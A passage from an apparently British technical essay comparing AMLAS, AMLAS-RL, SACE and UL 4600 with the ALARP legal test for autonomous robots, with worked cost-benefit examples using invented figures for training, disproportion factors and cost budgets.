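Paterson and colleagues do not show the arithmetic that leads from missed signs to 95% of frames. It matters because the percentages reveal little about risk unless the rest of the car is considered too. At an assumed 30 frames a second, a car travelling at 30 miles an hour captures about 180 frames of a sign over the last 80 metres. It could miss the sign in nine of those frames and stay within the limit, which is harmless if the misses are scattered. But if the testers pool the frames from all signs, a detector could also pass by finding nineteen signs in every frame and never finding the twentieth, perhaps because a branch half hides it. At the same frame rate, a detector just inside the 1% limit would report a sign that isn't there about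 every three seconds, so the car has to wait for matching detections in several frames before it brakes.

Much of the work in AMLAS is justification. The team has to explain why its measurable targets capture the original safety requirements and why its data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete enough. It also has to justify the type of model it chose and the tests it ran. Developers record their decisions and reasons in a development log, which could be very useful to someone checking whether a risk is ALARP.

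However, the log need not weigh cost against risk. The template for the learning stage lists cost among the team's constraints. Paterson and colleagues accept that design decisions will also reflect concerns such as reuse and interpretability, as long as the team shows it can still meet the safety requirements. In their example, the team saves computing time by starting from a model already trained for an autonomous truck. Asquith's test would require the team to ask whether training from scratch would have produced a safer detector, and whether the saving was large enough to justify the difference. Under AMLAS, it is enough that the detector meets its safety requirements.

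### Choosing among models that pass

Training is partly random, so repeating it produces different models, and several may meet every requirement. AMLAS directs the team to select the "optimal" one, considering any conflicts between requirements. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues suggest plotting missed signs against false detections and choosing a Pareto optimal model. A model is Pareto optimal if every candidate that beats it on one measure does worse on the other.

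Suppose a team has trained four models, with these invented results:

| Candidate | Frames with a missed sign | Frames with a false detection |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| B | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| C | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| D | 3.5% | 0.8% |

All four pass. B is better than D on both measures, so the team can discard D. A, B and C are all Pareto optimal, so to choose between them the team must judge how much worse one error is than the other. If a false detection does as much harm as $k$ missed frames, the team should minimise $m + kf$, where $m$ and $f$ are the percentages for missed frames and false detections. C is best at $k = 1$, B at $k = 4$ and A at $k = 10$. Paterson and colleagues ask the team to consider how each error would affect the car and to record its reasons, but they do not suggest a value for $k$.

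Discarding D is the step most like ALARP. B already exists and is safer in both respects, so if it costs no more to run, there is no sacrifice to justify keeping D. But the plot doesn't show money or time, and it includes only the models the team happened to train. Another week of training might produce a model that misses 1% of frames with 0.3% false detections, but AMLAS does not require the team to find out. Menon, Bloomfield and Clement's comparison of designs has the same weakness.

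During development, the team goes back to gather more data or change the requirements only when a model fails; otherwise it moves on to the next stage. Once the system is in service, the developer is supposed to check the component against its requirements and watch for changes that make the requirements themselves unsuitable. Paterson and colleagues describe a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer, where deployment revealed hazards that the designers had missed, such as a correct diagnosis with too little of the tissue marked. This prompted a review of the hazard analysis. Requirements can become stricter in this way when a new danger is found, but a developer who learns of a cheaper way to reduce a known danger has no instruction to go back.

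Setting the requirements has been the hard part in practice. Researchers have applied AMLAS to systems including the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. Paterson and colleagues report that the first two stages of AMLAS were a significant challenge because the condition and the hospital setting are so uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how the system might contribute to them. Paterson and colleagues still list the choice of precise metrics for safety requirements as an open question.

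### What AMLAS-RL changes

The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, which AMLAS never fitted closely. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), by Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, another York team, adapts the six stages into AMLAS-RL.

| Stage | AMLAS | AMLAS-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Allocates safety requirements to the component | No change |
| Requirements | Translates them into targets for a model | Needs little translation if the policy controls the whole machine; flags violations that conflict with the policy's goal |
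| Data | Produces datasets | Produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan |
| Learning | Logs design decisions | Also logs the reward function and any separate function for costs |
| Verification | Uses the verification data | Uses the verification plan, and looks for signs of reward hacking |
| Deployment | Logs erroneous outputs | Logs the sequences of states that led to a failure |

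The data stage changes because a policy learns from situations the simulator generates in response to its last action, rather than from a fixed set of labelled examples. Imrie and colleagues keep the four tests of good data and apply them to the simulator and the training plan. The simulator must reproduce real dynamics accurately, cover the operating environment completely, and produce sensor readings that resemble those of the deployed machine. The plan must make the policy explore widely and revisit situations where appropriate. A separate verification team writes its own plan, which the developers do not see while building the policy.

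The change to the requirements stage is more helpful for ALARP. Whether a single action is safe often depends on what the policy does next, so Imrie and colleagues judge whole sequences of actions. A requirement for a policy can therefore limit collisions per mission, which measures harm much more directly than a percentage of video frames does. Collisions per mission is also the quantity $J_C(\pi)$ that the cost budget $d$ limits. A developer who knows how $J_C(\pi)$ changes from one version of the policy to the next has most of the information needed to estimate the benefit of a further measure.

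AMLAS-RL gives no method for choosing $d$. Imrie and colleagues mention training under a constraint as one way to deal with violations, but the limits come from the scoping stage. In their worked example, which uses a simulated goods vehicle, they come from domain knowledge and a hazard study. Candidate policies may use different reward functions, so a team could train one policy for each of several values of $d$ and compare the results. That would be a decent start on an option appraisal, but AMLAS-RL requires only that the team pick the candidate that best satisfies the requirements.

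They also introduce the safety filter rather late. If the vehicle crashes or enters a dangerous area during deployment tests, the team may use its log of the failure to decide that a filter is needed. Under the presumption in HSE's guidance, a developer would consider a filter before anything had gone wrong, and would need a reason to leave it out.

### SACE and the definition of "sufficiently safe"

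AMLAS leaves the question of acceptable risk to the assessment of the whole machine, which SACE covers. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight stages. The developer defines where the machine will work, identifies hazardous scenarios and specifies how the machine must behave to be safe in them. The developer then derives detailed requirements, designs the machine, looks for failures the design could introduce, plans for operation outside the intended conditions and verifies the result.

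Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" exists outside their guidance, and they leave its justification to a separate document. They explain that people may accept more or less risk from an autonomous machine than from an equivalent conventional one, that autonomy creates new risks that must be weighed against its benefits, and that both judgements raise ethical issues.

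Version 1.1 of SACE, which York issued in July 2026, four years after the first version, still promises that document for the future. The revision mainly concerned verification. In the meantime, Hawkins and colleagues refer readers to York's online body of knowledge, which dates from 2020, and to a 2022 paper by Porter, Habli and McDermid on arguing that an autonomous system is ethically acceptable. For a developer who follows both documents, AMLAS therefore leaves the question of how much is enough to the safety case for the whole machine, and SACE leaves it to guidance that York has not yet published.

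Hawkins and colleagues use self-driving cars to show why the definition is hard. The Law Commission asked the public whether such a car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause accidents through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority. Parliament has since chosen the careful and competent driver as the benchmark, in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The nearest human equivalent of a delivery robot is a courier on foot, who hardly ever injures anyone, so a similar benchmark for the robot might be very demanding.

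The top-level template in SACE has a place for an argument that the definition of "sufficiently safe" is acceptable. SACE provides detailed templates for most of the other supporting arguments, but not for this one. A British developer could use the legal test, defining a machine as sufficiently safe if no one faces an unacceptable risk and every reasonably practicable measure has been taken. Every later claim that a hazard is "sufficiently" mitigated would then have that meaning, and the developer would have to prove it for each hazardous scenario.

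SACE is a good source of scenarios for this purpose. In one of its examples, a robot meets an object on its planned path and can carry on, slow down, change course, or stop and wait. The developer examines each choice twice, first assuming that the robot has detected the object and then assuming that it has not. Slowing down without changing course still leads to a collision, though a less severe one, and stopping may create an obstruction. Severity also depends on the object, since a collision may bruise an adult but break a small child's bones, and a wet floor can make the robot hit either of them faster than the developer expected. A developer who attached frequencies to these outcomes could estimate how much harm a lower speed or a larger margin would avoid.

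Hawkins and colleagues describe mitigation options without ranking them. For example, a self-driving car that reaches emergency roadworks could slow down and continue autonomously, keep its speed but control only its position in the lane while the driver does the rest, or slow down and share control in the same way. The developer has to justify the chosen strategy as a sufficient mitigation, but does not have to explain why it rejected a safer one.

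The same applies to margins. Sensors are imperfect, so a machine often needs to work to a stricter limit than the one its designers have shown to be safe. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 kilometres an hour, with gusts of up to 20, but uses 12 as its own limit. The developer must document this approximation and show that it is appropriate. To show that the risk was ALARP, the developer would also need to explain why 12 was better than 11, presumably by comparing the flights lost at the lower limit with the accidents avoided.

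Hawkins and colleagues set a stricter requirement for when a machine leaves its intended operating conditions, for example when a drone blows out to sea. The developer then needs a "minimum risk strategy", which might be to return to the permitted area or hand over to a human, and must minimise the risk of unsafe changes between autonomous and manual control. Taken literally, minimising risk is stricter than ALARP, because it leaves no room for cost. But they soften this by asking the developer to show that the strategy reduces the risk to a level stakeholders are prepared to accept. A delivery robot will probably have most of its collisions on ordinary pavements within its intended conditions, where the stricter wording doesn't apply and sufficient mitigation is enough.

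SACE also warns that the engineers who build a self-driving car decide whether its risk is acceptable, while its passengers and other road users bear that risk. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that engineers should document and communicate the basis for their decision. British law gives the people at risk more protection, because the engineers' employer must make the risk ALARP even if no pedestrian has objected.

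### UL 4600 and its prompts

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American non-profit that writes safety standards, published the first edition of UL 4600, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, in 2020. That edition used light road vehicles as its main example, though many of its provisions also suited other ground vehicles. The third and current edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers vehicles that operate without human supervision. It does not cover the particular job a vehicle does, such as delivering fragile cargo, so the developer of a delivery robot would need to add its own requirements.

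The current edition of UL 4600 (UL, 2023) requires the developer to argue that the vehicle's risk is acceptable, but its scope statement excludes the question of how much risk is acceptable to society, which it classes as a legal and policy issue. The scope statement also excludes ethical questions about acceptable risk and about how to compare the severity of different losses. It does not name ALARP or give any other rule for deciding when to stop reducing risk, so a developer may use ALARP or a weaker criterion.

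UL 4600 requires the developer to justify much more than AMLAS does. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that each clause states a requirement and then lists "prompt elements", which are topics for the developer to consider. The prompts come in four grades, which determine how easily the developer can depart from them. The developer must address every mandatory prompt. It can set aside a required prompt that cannot apply to its vehicle, such as one about machine learning when the vehicle uses none. It can depart from a highly recommended prompt if it gives a good reason, and it can treat a recommended prompt as a suggestion.

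This resembles the SCSC's advice on recording unused techniques. But a reason for departing from a UL 4600 prompt does not have to compare sacrifice with risk. A developer might say that a technique does not suit its design, or that the risk is acceptable without it. An HSE inspector would not accept the second reason if the technique was effective and took little money, time or trouble.

UL 4600's example about snow shows the difference. Operators who do not intend a vehicle to drive in snow must still deal with unforecast snow, because UL 4600 requires anyone who excludes a condition to argue that the exclusion does not itself create an unacceptable risk. In the example, the safety case shows that the vehicle can end its journey by stopping in its lane, and that snow is so rare in the area that the extra risk from occasional stops is acceptable. As in *Marshall v Gotham*, rarity would be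 only part of an ALARP argument, which would also have to cover what it would take for the vehicle to pull over to the side of the road before stopping.

UL describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case, and expects design teams to add to its lists of prompts. A developer must therefore look for hazards and issues that the standard left out, but can stop once it has considered every relevant topic and argued that the remaining risk is acceptable.

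An assessor will not usually re-examine that argument. In the unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in September 2021, Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer and a principal contributor to the standard, explains that the assessor must be independent but can work for the same company. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team assess its technical substance. The assessor then reports how far the developer has conformed to the standard, without revealing the contents of the safety case. An HSE inspector who received only this report would know that an argument about risk existed but would still have to ask for it.

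Koopman also emphasises that UL 4600 does not prescribe a technology or design. Nat Beuse, who headed safety at Uber's self-driving division and served on the standard's technical panel, told Mobility Engineering, "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it." The standard can therefore still apply when technology changes, but it cannot provide the fixed benchmark that HSE's inspectors look for in relevant good practice.

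The standard is stronger on what happens after release. It asks developers to use safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold, each tied to a claim in the safety case. A safety case might claim that a robot passes within 20 centimetres of a pedestrian less than once in 1,000 kilometres (the figures are invented). The developer counts these near misses in service. If they happen more often than claimed, the claim is false even if nobody has been hurt, and the developer has to correct the robot or the argument that relied on the claim.

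Indicators of this kind would suit an ALARP demonstration well, because they test the risk estimates on which the developer based its decisions. But if near misses are ten times rarer than the threshold allows, the safety case stands, and nothing requires the developer to ask whether it could cheaply make them rarer still.

### Net risk and several constraints at once

A popular way to fill the gap that all three documents leave is to require a *positive risk balance*. A self-driving vehicle is acceptable on this view if it causes less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. If $R_k^0$ is the present yearly harm to group $k$ (passengers, cyclists, pedestrians and so on) and $R_k$ is the harm with the new vehicles, the condition is

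$$\sum_k R_k < \sum_k R_k^0.$$

Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, argue that this is not enough. Their 2024 paper *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* proposes that a system is safe only if it meets all of its safety constraints, so a wide margin on one does not make up for breaking another. One constraint can be a limit on net risk. Others might forbid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, driving in a way that would be negligent in a human, or disregarding accepted safety standards.

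Suppose robots replace the vans that deliver parcels in a town, and serious injuries fall from ten a year to six. Blind pedestrians used to suffer one of these injuries a year and now suffer four (all figures invented). The risk balance is positive, but blind pedestrians face four times their previous risk for a benefit that goes mostly to others. A constraint that no group's risk may rise, $R_k \le R_k^0$ for every $k$, would rule the robots out.

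A driver who runs a red light and hits someone cannot escape liability by pointing to years of careful driving. Koopman and Widen see no reason why a company should be able to excuse the same behaviour in its vehicle by pointing to a good average safety record.

An advocate of ALARP could accept nearly all of this, since HSE's framework already limits the risk to each individual and takes account of public concern. Under ALARP, the developer in the example would also have to consider whether anything could reduce the four injuries to blind pedestrians. An audible warning would probably be cheap, so the developer would have to fit one even though the risk balance was already positive.

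The advocate would then point out that a list of constraints, like a cost budget, doesn't distinguish between systems that satisfy it. Two robots might meet every constraint while one causes half as many injuries as the other. If the safer robot costs only slightly more, British law requires it, but under Koopman and Widen's definition both are safe.

Koopman and Widen could answer by adding a constraint that every reasonably practicable measure be taken. Their definition allows this, and it would remove most of the disagreement. The two sides would still disagree if the warning does not work, every other remedy is grossly disproportionate, and the risk to each blind pedestrian is still in the tolerable region. The robots would then pass the ALARP test but violate the constraint against shifting risk. The ALARP advocate would say that the robots prevent a net four injuries a year, which a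 ban would give up. Koopman and Widen would reply that this benefit does not entitle anyone to impose the extra injuries on people who did not agree to them.

Koopman and Widen have the stronger argument on one practical point. An ALARP appraisal usually compares the sacrifice with a single total benefit $B$, so a measure that helps passengers at the expense of pedestrians can look worthwhile. A developer can avoid this problem by estimating the benefit separately for each group and checking the constraints before comparing benefits with the sacrifice. ALARP is more useful for deciding when to stop, because it alone of the two approaches requires a reason for leaving out a measure when every limit has been met.

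### What is left for the developer to add

The table compares the three documents with the parts of an ALARP demonstration.

| Part of the demonstration | AMLAS and AMLAS-RL | SACE | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on tolerable risk | An input | An input, with a place for an argument that it is acceptable | Left to the developer and to public policy |
| Hazards | An input | A detailed method for finding them | Extensive prompts |
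| List of further measures | The models that the team has trained | Possible mitigations for each hazard | Some, through the prompts |
| Risk that each measure avoids | Test results for each trained model | Scenarios and their severity, without totals | Left to the developer |
| Sacrifice that each measure requires | Only as a constraint on development | Left to the developer | Left to the developer |
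| Test of gross disproportion | None | None | None in its scope |
| Evidence that the requirements are met | Detailed method | Detailed method | Criteria for judging it |
| Review in service | Monitoring of the component and its requirements | Mostly outside its scope | Safety performance indicators |

AMLAS, SACE and UL 4600 are strongest on finding hazards and proving that a requirement is met. These are large parts of the work, and an ALARP demonstration without them would have no reliable figures to use. The gaps in the documents all concern measures that the developer could still take after meeting the requirement.

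A developer can add these within York's structure. The limit on tolerable risk and the legal test belong in the argument that SACE attaches to its definition of "sufficiently safe". The comparisons belong in the AMLAS development log, which already records why the team chose one model over another. An entry for a delivery robot might record that halving the cost budget would take £4,000 of computing and staff time, slow deliveries by 2% and prevent an estimated 40 collisions a year (invented figures), and that the developer therefore adopted the smaller budget. If the developer had refused, it would have to put a value on the 40 collisions and the slower deliveries in the entry, and show that the sacrifice was grossly larger than the benefit.

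## Comparing options when a safety setting can take any value

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has since withdrawn, reduced an ALARP demonstration to two questions for sites that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals. The operator had to answer "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" For a trained policy, the second question is the hard one because the developer can always do a little more, and so needs a reason for stopping at one setting rather than the next.

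An option appraisal supplies that reason in five steps:

1. List the further measures available, singly and in combination.
2. Estimate how much risk each would remove, measured from the same starting point.
3. Put a money value on that reduction.
4. Compare the value with the sacrifice.
5. Adopt whatever is not grossly disproportionate, and stop when nothing left on the list passes.

HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a note for inspectors of hazardous installations, sets out the rules for the comparison. Duty-holders must adopt every reasonably practicable option or combination of options, and must judge them all against the same baseline. If a measure brings them savings, they subtract those from its sacrifice, and if it moves risk onto other people, they subtract the added risk from its benefit.

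For many ALARP decisions, HSE does not expect a detailed cost-benefit analysis, and it does not accept one as a reason to depart from existing good practice. Railway companies seem to work similarly. The rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), interviewed train operators and other duty-holders for *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2025). They mostly followed standards, though about half could point to a decision that a quantified analysis had informed.

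In *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail*, Godfrey and Hines (2026) describe how Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's track, applied a new calculation tool to recommendations from three accident investigations. Network Rail refused to modify existing train-protection equipment but agreed to improve how it manages trackside vegetation. Godfrey and Hines, both directors at the rail regulator, add that the regulator is looking at how inspectors might use cost-benefit analysis where no established benchmark exists, as is usually the case with a trained policy.

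### Valuing the harm

In British appraisals, analysts use the *value of a prevented fatality* to convert a reduced risk of death into money. In *The Green Book 2026* (2026), its guide to appraisal, the Treasury stresses that this is the value of a small change in risk, not of a life. If a measure lowers the yearly risk of death by one in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, it prevents one expected death a year, and the analyst counts that benefit as one value of a prevented fatality.

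ORR gives the value of preventing a death as £2,467,000 for 2024. RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, updated the figure again during 2025–26, according to its *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates*. The official source is the Department for Transport's *TAG data book* (2018), which the department updates regularly and expects to change again in December 2026. A developer should take the current value from there, because the figures in older guidance are much too low. HSE's note on hazardous installations, for example, put the value at about £1 million, less than half of ORR's 2024 figure.

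A pavement robot will injure far more people than it kills, so its developer also needs values for injuries. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* has road-casualty averages for the whole of Great Britain, which the table below applies to an invented fleet. (Despite the title, the casualty values are at 2023 prices.)

| Outcome | Expected number a year (invented) | Value of each | Harm a year |
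|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.01 | £2,411,659 | £24,117 |
| Serious injury | 0.2 | £271,003 | £54,201 |
| Slight injury | 1.2 | £20,892 | £25,070 |
| Total | | | £103,388 |

Deaths make up less than a quarter of the total. A developer who counted only deaths would undervalue every further measure about fourfold.

Harm in later years counts for slightly less than harm now. HSE discounts costs at the Treasury's rate of 3.5% a year, but health and safety benefits at an effective rate of 1.5%, because people value safety more as they grow richer. If the fleet stays in service for five years, the present value of its harm is about £500,000 on the day it starts work. The Department for Transport has announced changes to its discount rates, but a change of a percentage point or so would barely alter the total over five years.

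### The size of the disproportion factor

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline operators' draft summary of HSE's view, gives the disproportion factor $F$ as 1 or more, depending on circumstances. There is no formula for $F$, so HSE's inspectors use rules of thumb that date back to HSE's evidence to the 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station.

The consultancy Arup collected factors from several industries for ORR in 2025. The table combines some of these with the factors from HSE's guidance and the ratio that Transport for London and ScotRail described to ORR in its own review.

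| Who uses the factor | Situation | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, from the Sizewell B inquiry | Risks to workers | Up to 3 |
| HSE, from the Sizewell B inquiry | Low risks to the public | 2 |
| HSE, from the Sizewell B inquiry | High risks to the public | 10 |
| HSE, hazardous installations | Near the broadly acceptable region | At least 1, possibly at least 2 |
| HSE, hazardous installations | At the limit of what is tolerable | At least 10 |
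| Transport for London and ScotRail | Typical decisions | 3 |
| A Canadian main-line railway | All | 3 to 8 |
| A British energy operator | Rising with individual risk | 1 to 100 |

HSE has been inconsistent about the top of the range. In its note on hazardous installations, it treats a factor of 10 as a minimum at the limit of what is tolerable. In its withdrawn chemical guidance, HSE mentioned 10 as a suggested maximum and admitted that it was unclear how the factor should rise with risk.

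For the invented fleet, one expected death a century, spread over 50,000 pedestrians, gives each a yearly risk of one in five million. This low public risk suggests a factor of about 2. But HSE wants individual risk calculated for the people in greatest danger, and a wheelchair user who lives beside the depot may meet the robots fifty times a day and so face a higher risk. Because no single value of $F$ is well established, the developer does best to calculate with several and see whether the decision changes.

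### Where to stop training

Let $x$ measure how far the developer has moved a setting towards safety. $H(x)$ is the value of the harm that remains and $S(x)$ is the total sacrifice so far. The developer must go from $x$ to $x+h$ unless

$$S(x+h) - S(x) > F\,[H(x) - H(x+h)].$$

Dividing both sides by $h$ and making the step smaller and smaller turns the two differences into slopes. The developer therefore continues until

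$$S'(x^*) = -F\,H'(x^*),$$

where the left side is the marginal sacrifice, meaning the sacrifice per unit of further movement, and $-H'$ is the marginal benefit. The minus sign is there because harm falls as $x$ rises. In words, the developer stops when the marginal sacrifice equals $F$ times the marginal benefit.

Suppose that $x$ counts doublings of the policy's training and that the harm starts at £500,000. Each doubling removes 20% of whatever harm remains. The first costs £2,000 in computing and staff time, and every later one costs twice as much as the one before. (All of this is invented, and it leaves out lost performance and any new risks.)

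| Doubling | Sacrifice | Harm avoided | Sacrifice ÷ harm avoided | Harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2,000 | £100,000 | 0.02 | £400,000 |
| 2 | £4,000 | £80,000 | 0.05 | £320,000 |
| 3 | £8,000 | £64,000 | 0.13 | £256,000 |
| 4 | £16,000 | £51,200 | 0.31 | £204,800 |
| 5 | £32,000 | £40,960 | 0.78 | £163,840 |
| 6 | £64,000 | £32,768 | 1.95 | £131,072 |
| 7 | £128,000 | £26,214 | 4.88 | £104,858 |
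| 8 | £256,000 | £20,972 | 12.2 | £83,886 |

At $F = 1$, an ordinary cost-benefit test, the developer stops after five doublings, at $F = 3$ after six, and at $F = 10$ after seven. If training could stop partway through a doubling, the formula would give 4.8, 6.0 and 7.3 doublings.

The factor $F$ matters less here than the legal dispute over "grossly" might suggest. Each doubling costs twice as much as the last and avoids four-fifths as much harm, so the ratio of cost to harm avoided is multiplied by 2.5 at each step and soon exceeds any factor in the usual range. Raising $F$ from 1 to 10 costs the developer another £192,000 and avoids another £59,000 of harm. For a setting whose ratio grew slowly, the same change in $F$ would move the stopping point much further.

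The slope rule works when the ratio keeps rising. But training sometimes stalls and then improves suddenly, in which case the ratio can cross $F$ more than once. The developer should then choose the setting that minimizes $S(x) + F\,H(x)$, the total sacrifice plus the remaining harm weighted by $F$. When the ratio keeps rising, both methods give the same answer.

HSE says that duty-holders should vary their assumptions, particularly when they use the analysis to justify doing no more. Here the 20% assumption matters very little at most factors. At factors of 1, 3 and 10, the developer stops after five, six and seven doublings respectively, whether each doubling removes 10% or 30% of the remaining harm, because a bigger early reduction leaves less for later doublings to remove. At $F = 2$ the assumption does change the answer. The sixth doubling passes with a ratio of 1.95 if each doubling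 removes 20%, but fails with 2.17 if each removes 10%.

The starting figure for harm matters far more. HSE warns that estimates of how often an accident will happen can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The test uses only the product of $F$ and the harm, so a developer who underestimates the harm tenfold and sets $F$ to a generous 10 stops exactly where an ordinary cost-benefit test with the right figure would. An inspector with limited time should probably check the accident estimate before arguing about $F$.

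### More training or different training

The example treats training as a single quantity, but what the policy trains on can matter more than how long it trains. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025) describes US Army-funded work on an autonomous drone. In baseline conditions, the drone kept its minimum separation and succeeded every time. When the team disturbed the conditions to expose failures, a new type of obstacle cut the success rate to 90%, and heavy wind cut it to 55%.

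They added wind to the training curriculum, and the success rate rose from 55% to 95%, so failures fell from 45 to five in every hundred attempts. At the invented rate of 20% per doubling, the developer in the example would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times as much training, for a similar reduction.

The result is a limited guide to ALARP because Senczyszyn and colleagues report neither the cost of the change nor whether the drone became worse at avoiding the new obstacle. They also chose the wind training after seeing the drone fail in wind, so the gain is probably larger than a developer would get from adding a random training condition. The result does show that a list of options containing only "train for longer" can leave out the best one. A developer should find out where the failures come from before adding more of the same training.

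### One package or several steps

Suppose the developer in the training example considers only one option, a run of ten doublings. The run would cost £2,046,000 and avoid £446,000 of harm, a ratio of 4.6. At $F = 3$ the developer rejects it and does no extra training, even though the first doubling alone would have cost £2,000 and avoided £100,000 of harm.

A run of nine doublings would cost £1,022,000 and avoid £433,000 of harm. The ratio of cost to harm avoided is 2.4, so the run passes at $F = 3$ and the developer must buy all nine. But the last three doublings cost £896,000 and avoid only £64,000 of harm, a ratio of 14. They pass because they are assessed together with the early doublings, which avoid far more harm per pound.

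| Factor | Doublings required, judged one at a time | Largest single package that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 10 | 7 | 11 |

The two columns differ only in the size of the step; the training, prices and factor are the same. At $F = 3$, a developer can end up with zero, six or nine doublings, depending on which packages they propose.

HSE's guidance does not clearly settle which is right. Its rule is that every reasonably practicable combination of measures must go ahead, with each combination judged against the same baseline. Read literally, this requires nine doublings. But this reading makes the answer depend on when someone asks. Before training starts, an inspector could demand nine doublings. After six, the inspector would find that the seventh is not reasonably practicable on its own, and that the seventh, eighth and ninth together fail the test by a wide margin.

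Comparing options in small steps avoids this problem and fits the reasoning in *Edwards* better, because Asquith weighed a sacrifice against the risk it would avert. The last three doublings cost £896,000 and avert £64,000 of harm, and the excellent value of the first doubling does not affect that comparison.

In the table, packages lead to more training, so someone who puts safety first might still prefer them. But a package can just as easily be used to refuse everything, and the developer usually draws up the list. If the law should require more caution, a court or regulator can raise $F$ openly.

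HSE's common baseline is still useful because it lets the developer subtract one option's totals from another's. Nine doublings cost £896,000 more than six and avoid £64,000 more harm. The expression $S + FH$ also lets the developer compare options directly. At $F = 3$, six doublings are by far the best of the three options, with a total of about £519,000, compared with about £1,223,000 for nine doublings and £1,500,000 for no extra training.

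Steps can also be too small. A new camera may not prevent any collisions until the developer retrains the policy to use its images, and that retraining can't happen without the camera. Judged separately, each would count as a sacrifice that doesn't reduce risk. The developer should use the smallest steps that reduce risk by themselves, and treat measures that work only together as one step. If every release has the fixed cost of a round of checks, the developer should work out the steps on paper, pick the stopping point, and pay for the checks once.

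Rejecting a cheap partial measure because the full measure is too expensive is the worse mistake, since it leaves in place harm that could have been removed for very little money. Nexus, which runs the Tyne and Wear Metro, avoided this mistake when it looked for ways to prevent escalator accidents. According to ORR, Nexus found that re-engineering the escalators would be grossly disproportionate because the injuries tended to be minor. It then paid for an education programme aimed at vulnerable people, passengers with luggage and those who had been drinking. A robot developer who rejects a £400,000 sensor upgrade (an invented price) should likewise consider using a better sensor on only the busiest routes, or keeping the old sensor and lowering the speed on those routes.

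HSE will not accept a less protective option merely because it is significantly cheaper, so a developer who has made the cheap part of a risk reduction must still make the expensive part if that is also reasonably practicable.

### The training penalty as a price

Tightening the cost budget $d$ usually makes a robot slower or more hesitant, and the developer needs to know how much reward the robot will lose. Training under a budget provides an estimate with almost no extra work, because it already produces a penalty $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, for each expected collision. Once $\lambda$ has settled, it approximates the reward lost for each unit by which the developer tightens $d$.

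To see why, let $V(d)$ be the highest expected reward that any policy can earn within the budget $d$. Suppose the trained policy achieves this and uses the whole budget. It then scores $V(d) - \lambda d$ on reward minus penalised collisions, which is what the algorithm maximises, so no other policy scores higher. A policy that meets a tighter budget $d'$ and earns $V(d')$ must obey the same limit, so

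$$V(d') - \lambda d' \le V(d) - \lambda d, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad V(d) - V(d') \ge \lambda\,(d - d').$$

Tightening the budget therefore costs at least $\lambda$ times the change. Repeating the argument from the tighter budget, with its own settled penalty $\lambda'$, gives an upper limit:

$$\lambda\,(d - d') \;\le\; V(d) - V(d') \;\le\; \lambda'\,(d - d').$$

For a tiny change the two penalties are nearly equal, and $\lambda$ is simply the slope of $V$ at $d$.

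To turn this into a test, the developer needs two prices. Let $p$ be the money value of one unit of reward and $v$ the average value of the harm in one collision. Avoiding one expected collision by tightening the budget then sacrifices about $p\lambda$ and gains $v$. Leaving aside the cost of retraining, the developer should keep tightening while

$$p\,\lambda \le F\,v.$$

Suppose the fleet makes 200,000 deliveries and has 200 collisions a year. Its yearly harm of about £103,000 is then roughly £500 per collision. Suppose also that the policy earns one unit of reward for each on-time delivery, which is worth £2 to the firm. The developer trains a policy at each of four budgets and records the value at which the penalty settles (the penalties here are invented).

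| Budget, in collisions per 1,000 deliveries | Settled penalty $\lambda$ | Sacrifice per collision avoided | Sacrifice ÷ harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 200 | £400 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 300 | £600 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 450 | £900 | 1.8 |
| 0.4 | 700 | £1,400 | 2.8 |

At $F = 3$ the developer should go at least as far as 0.4. At $F = 2$ it should go somewhat further than 0.6, but these figures don't settle whether it should go all the way to 0.4. Moving from 0.6 to 0.4 would avoid 40 collisions a year, worth £20,000, and by the limits above would lose between £36,000 and £56,000 of deliveries. $F$ times the benefit is £40,000, which falls within that range. The developer can train another policy at 0.5 to find out more. If that run costs £4,000 and the move to 0.5 avoids 20 collisions a year for five years, the run adds less than 0.1 to the ratio of cost to benefit.

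If the penalty is zero, the policy already keeps collisions within the budget without being penalized for them. The developer can lower the budget to the actual collision rate without losing reward, so leaving it higher is unjustified.

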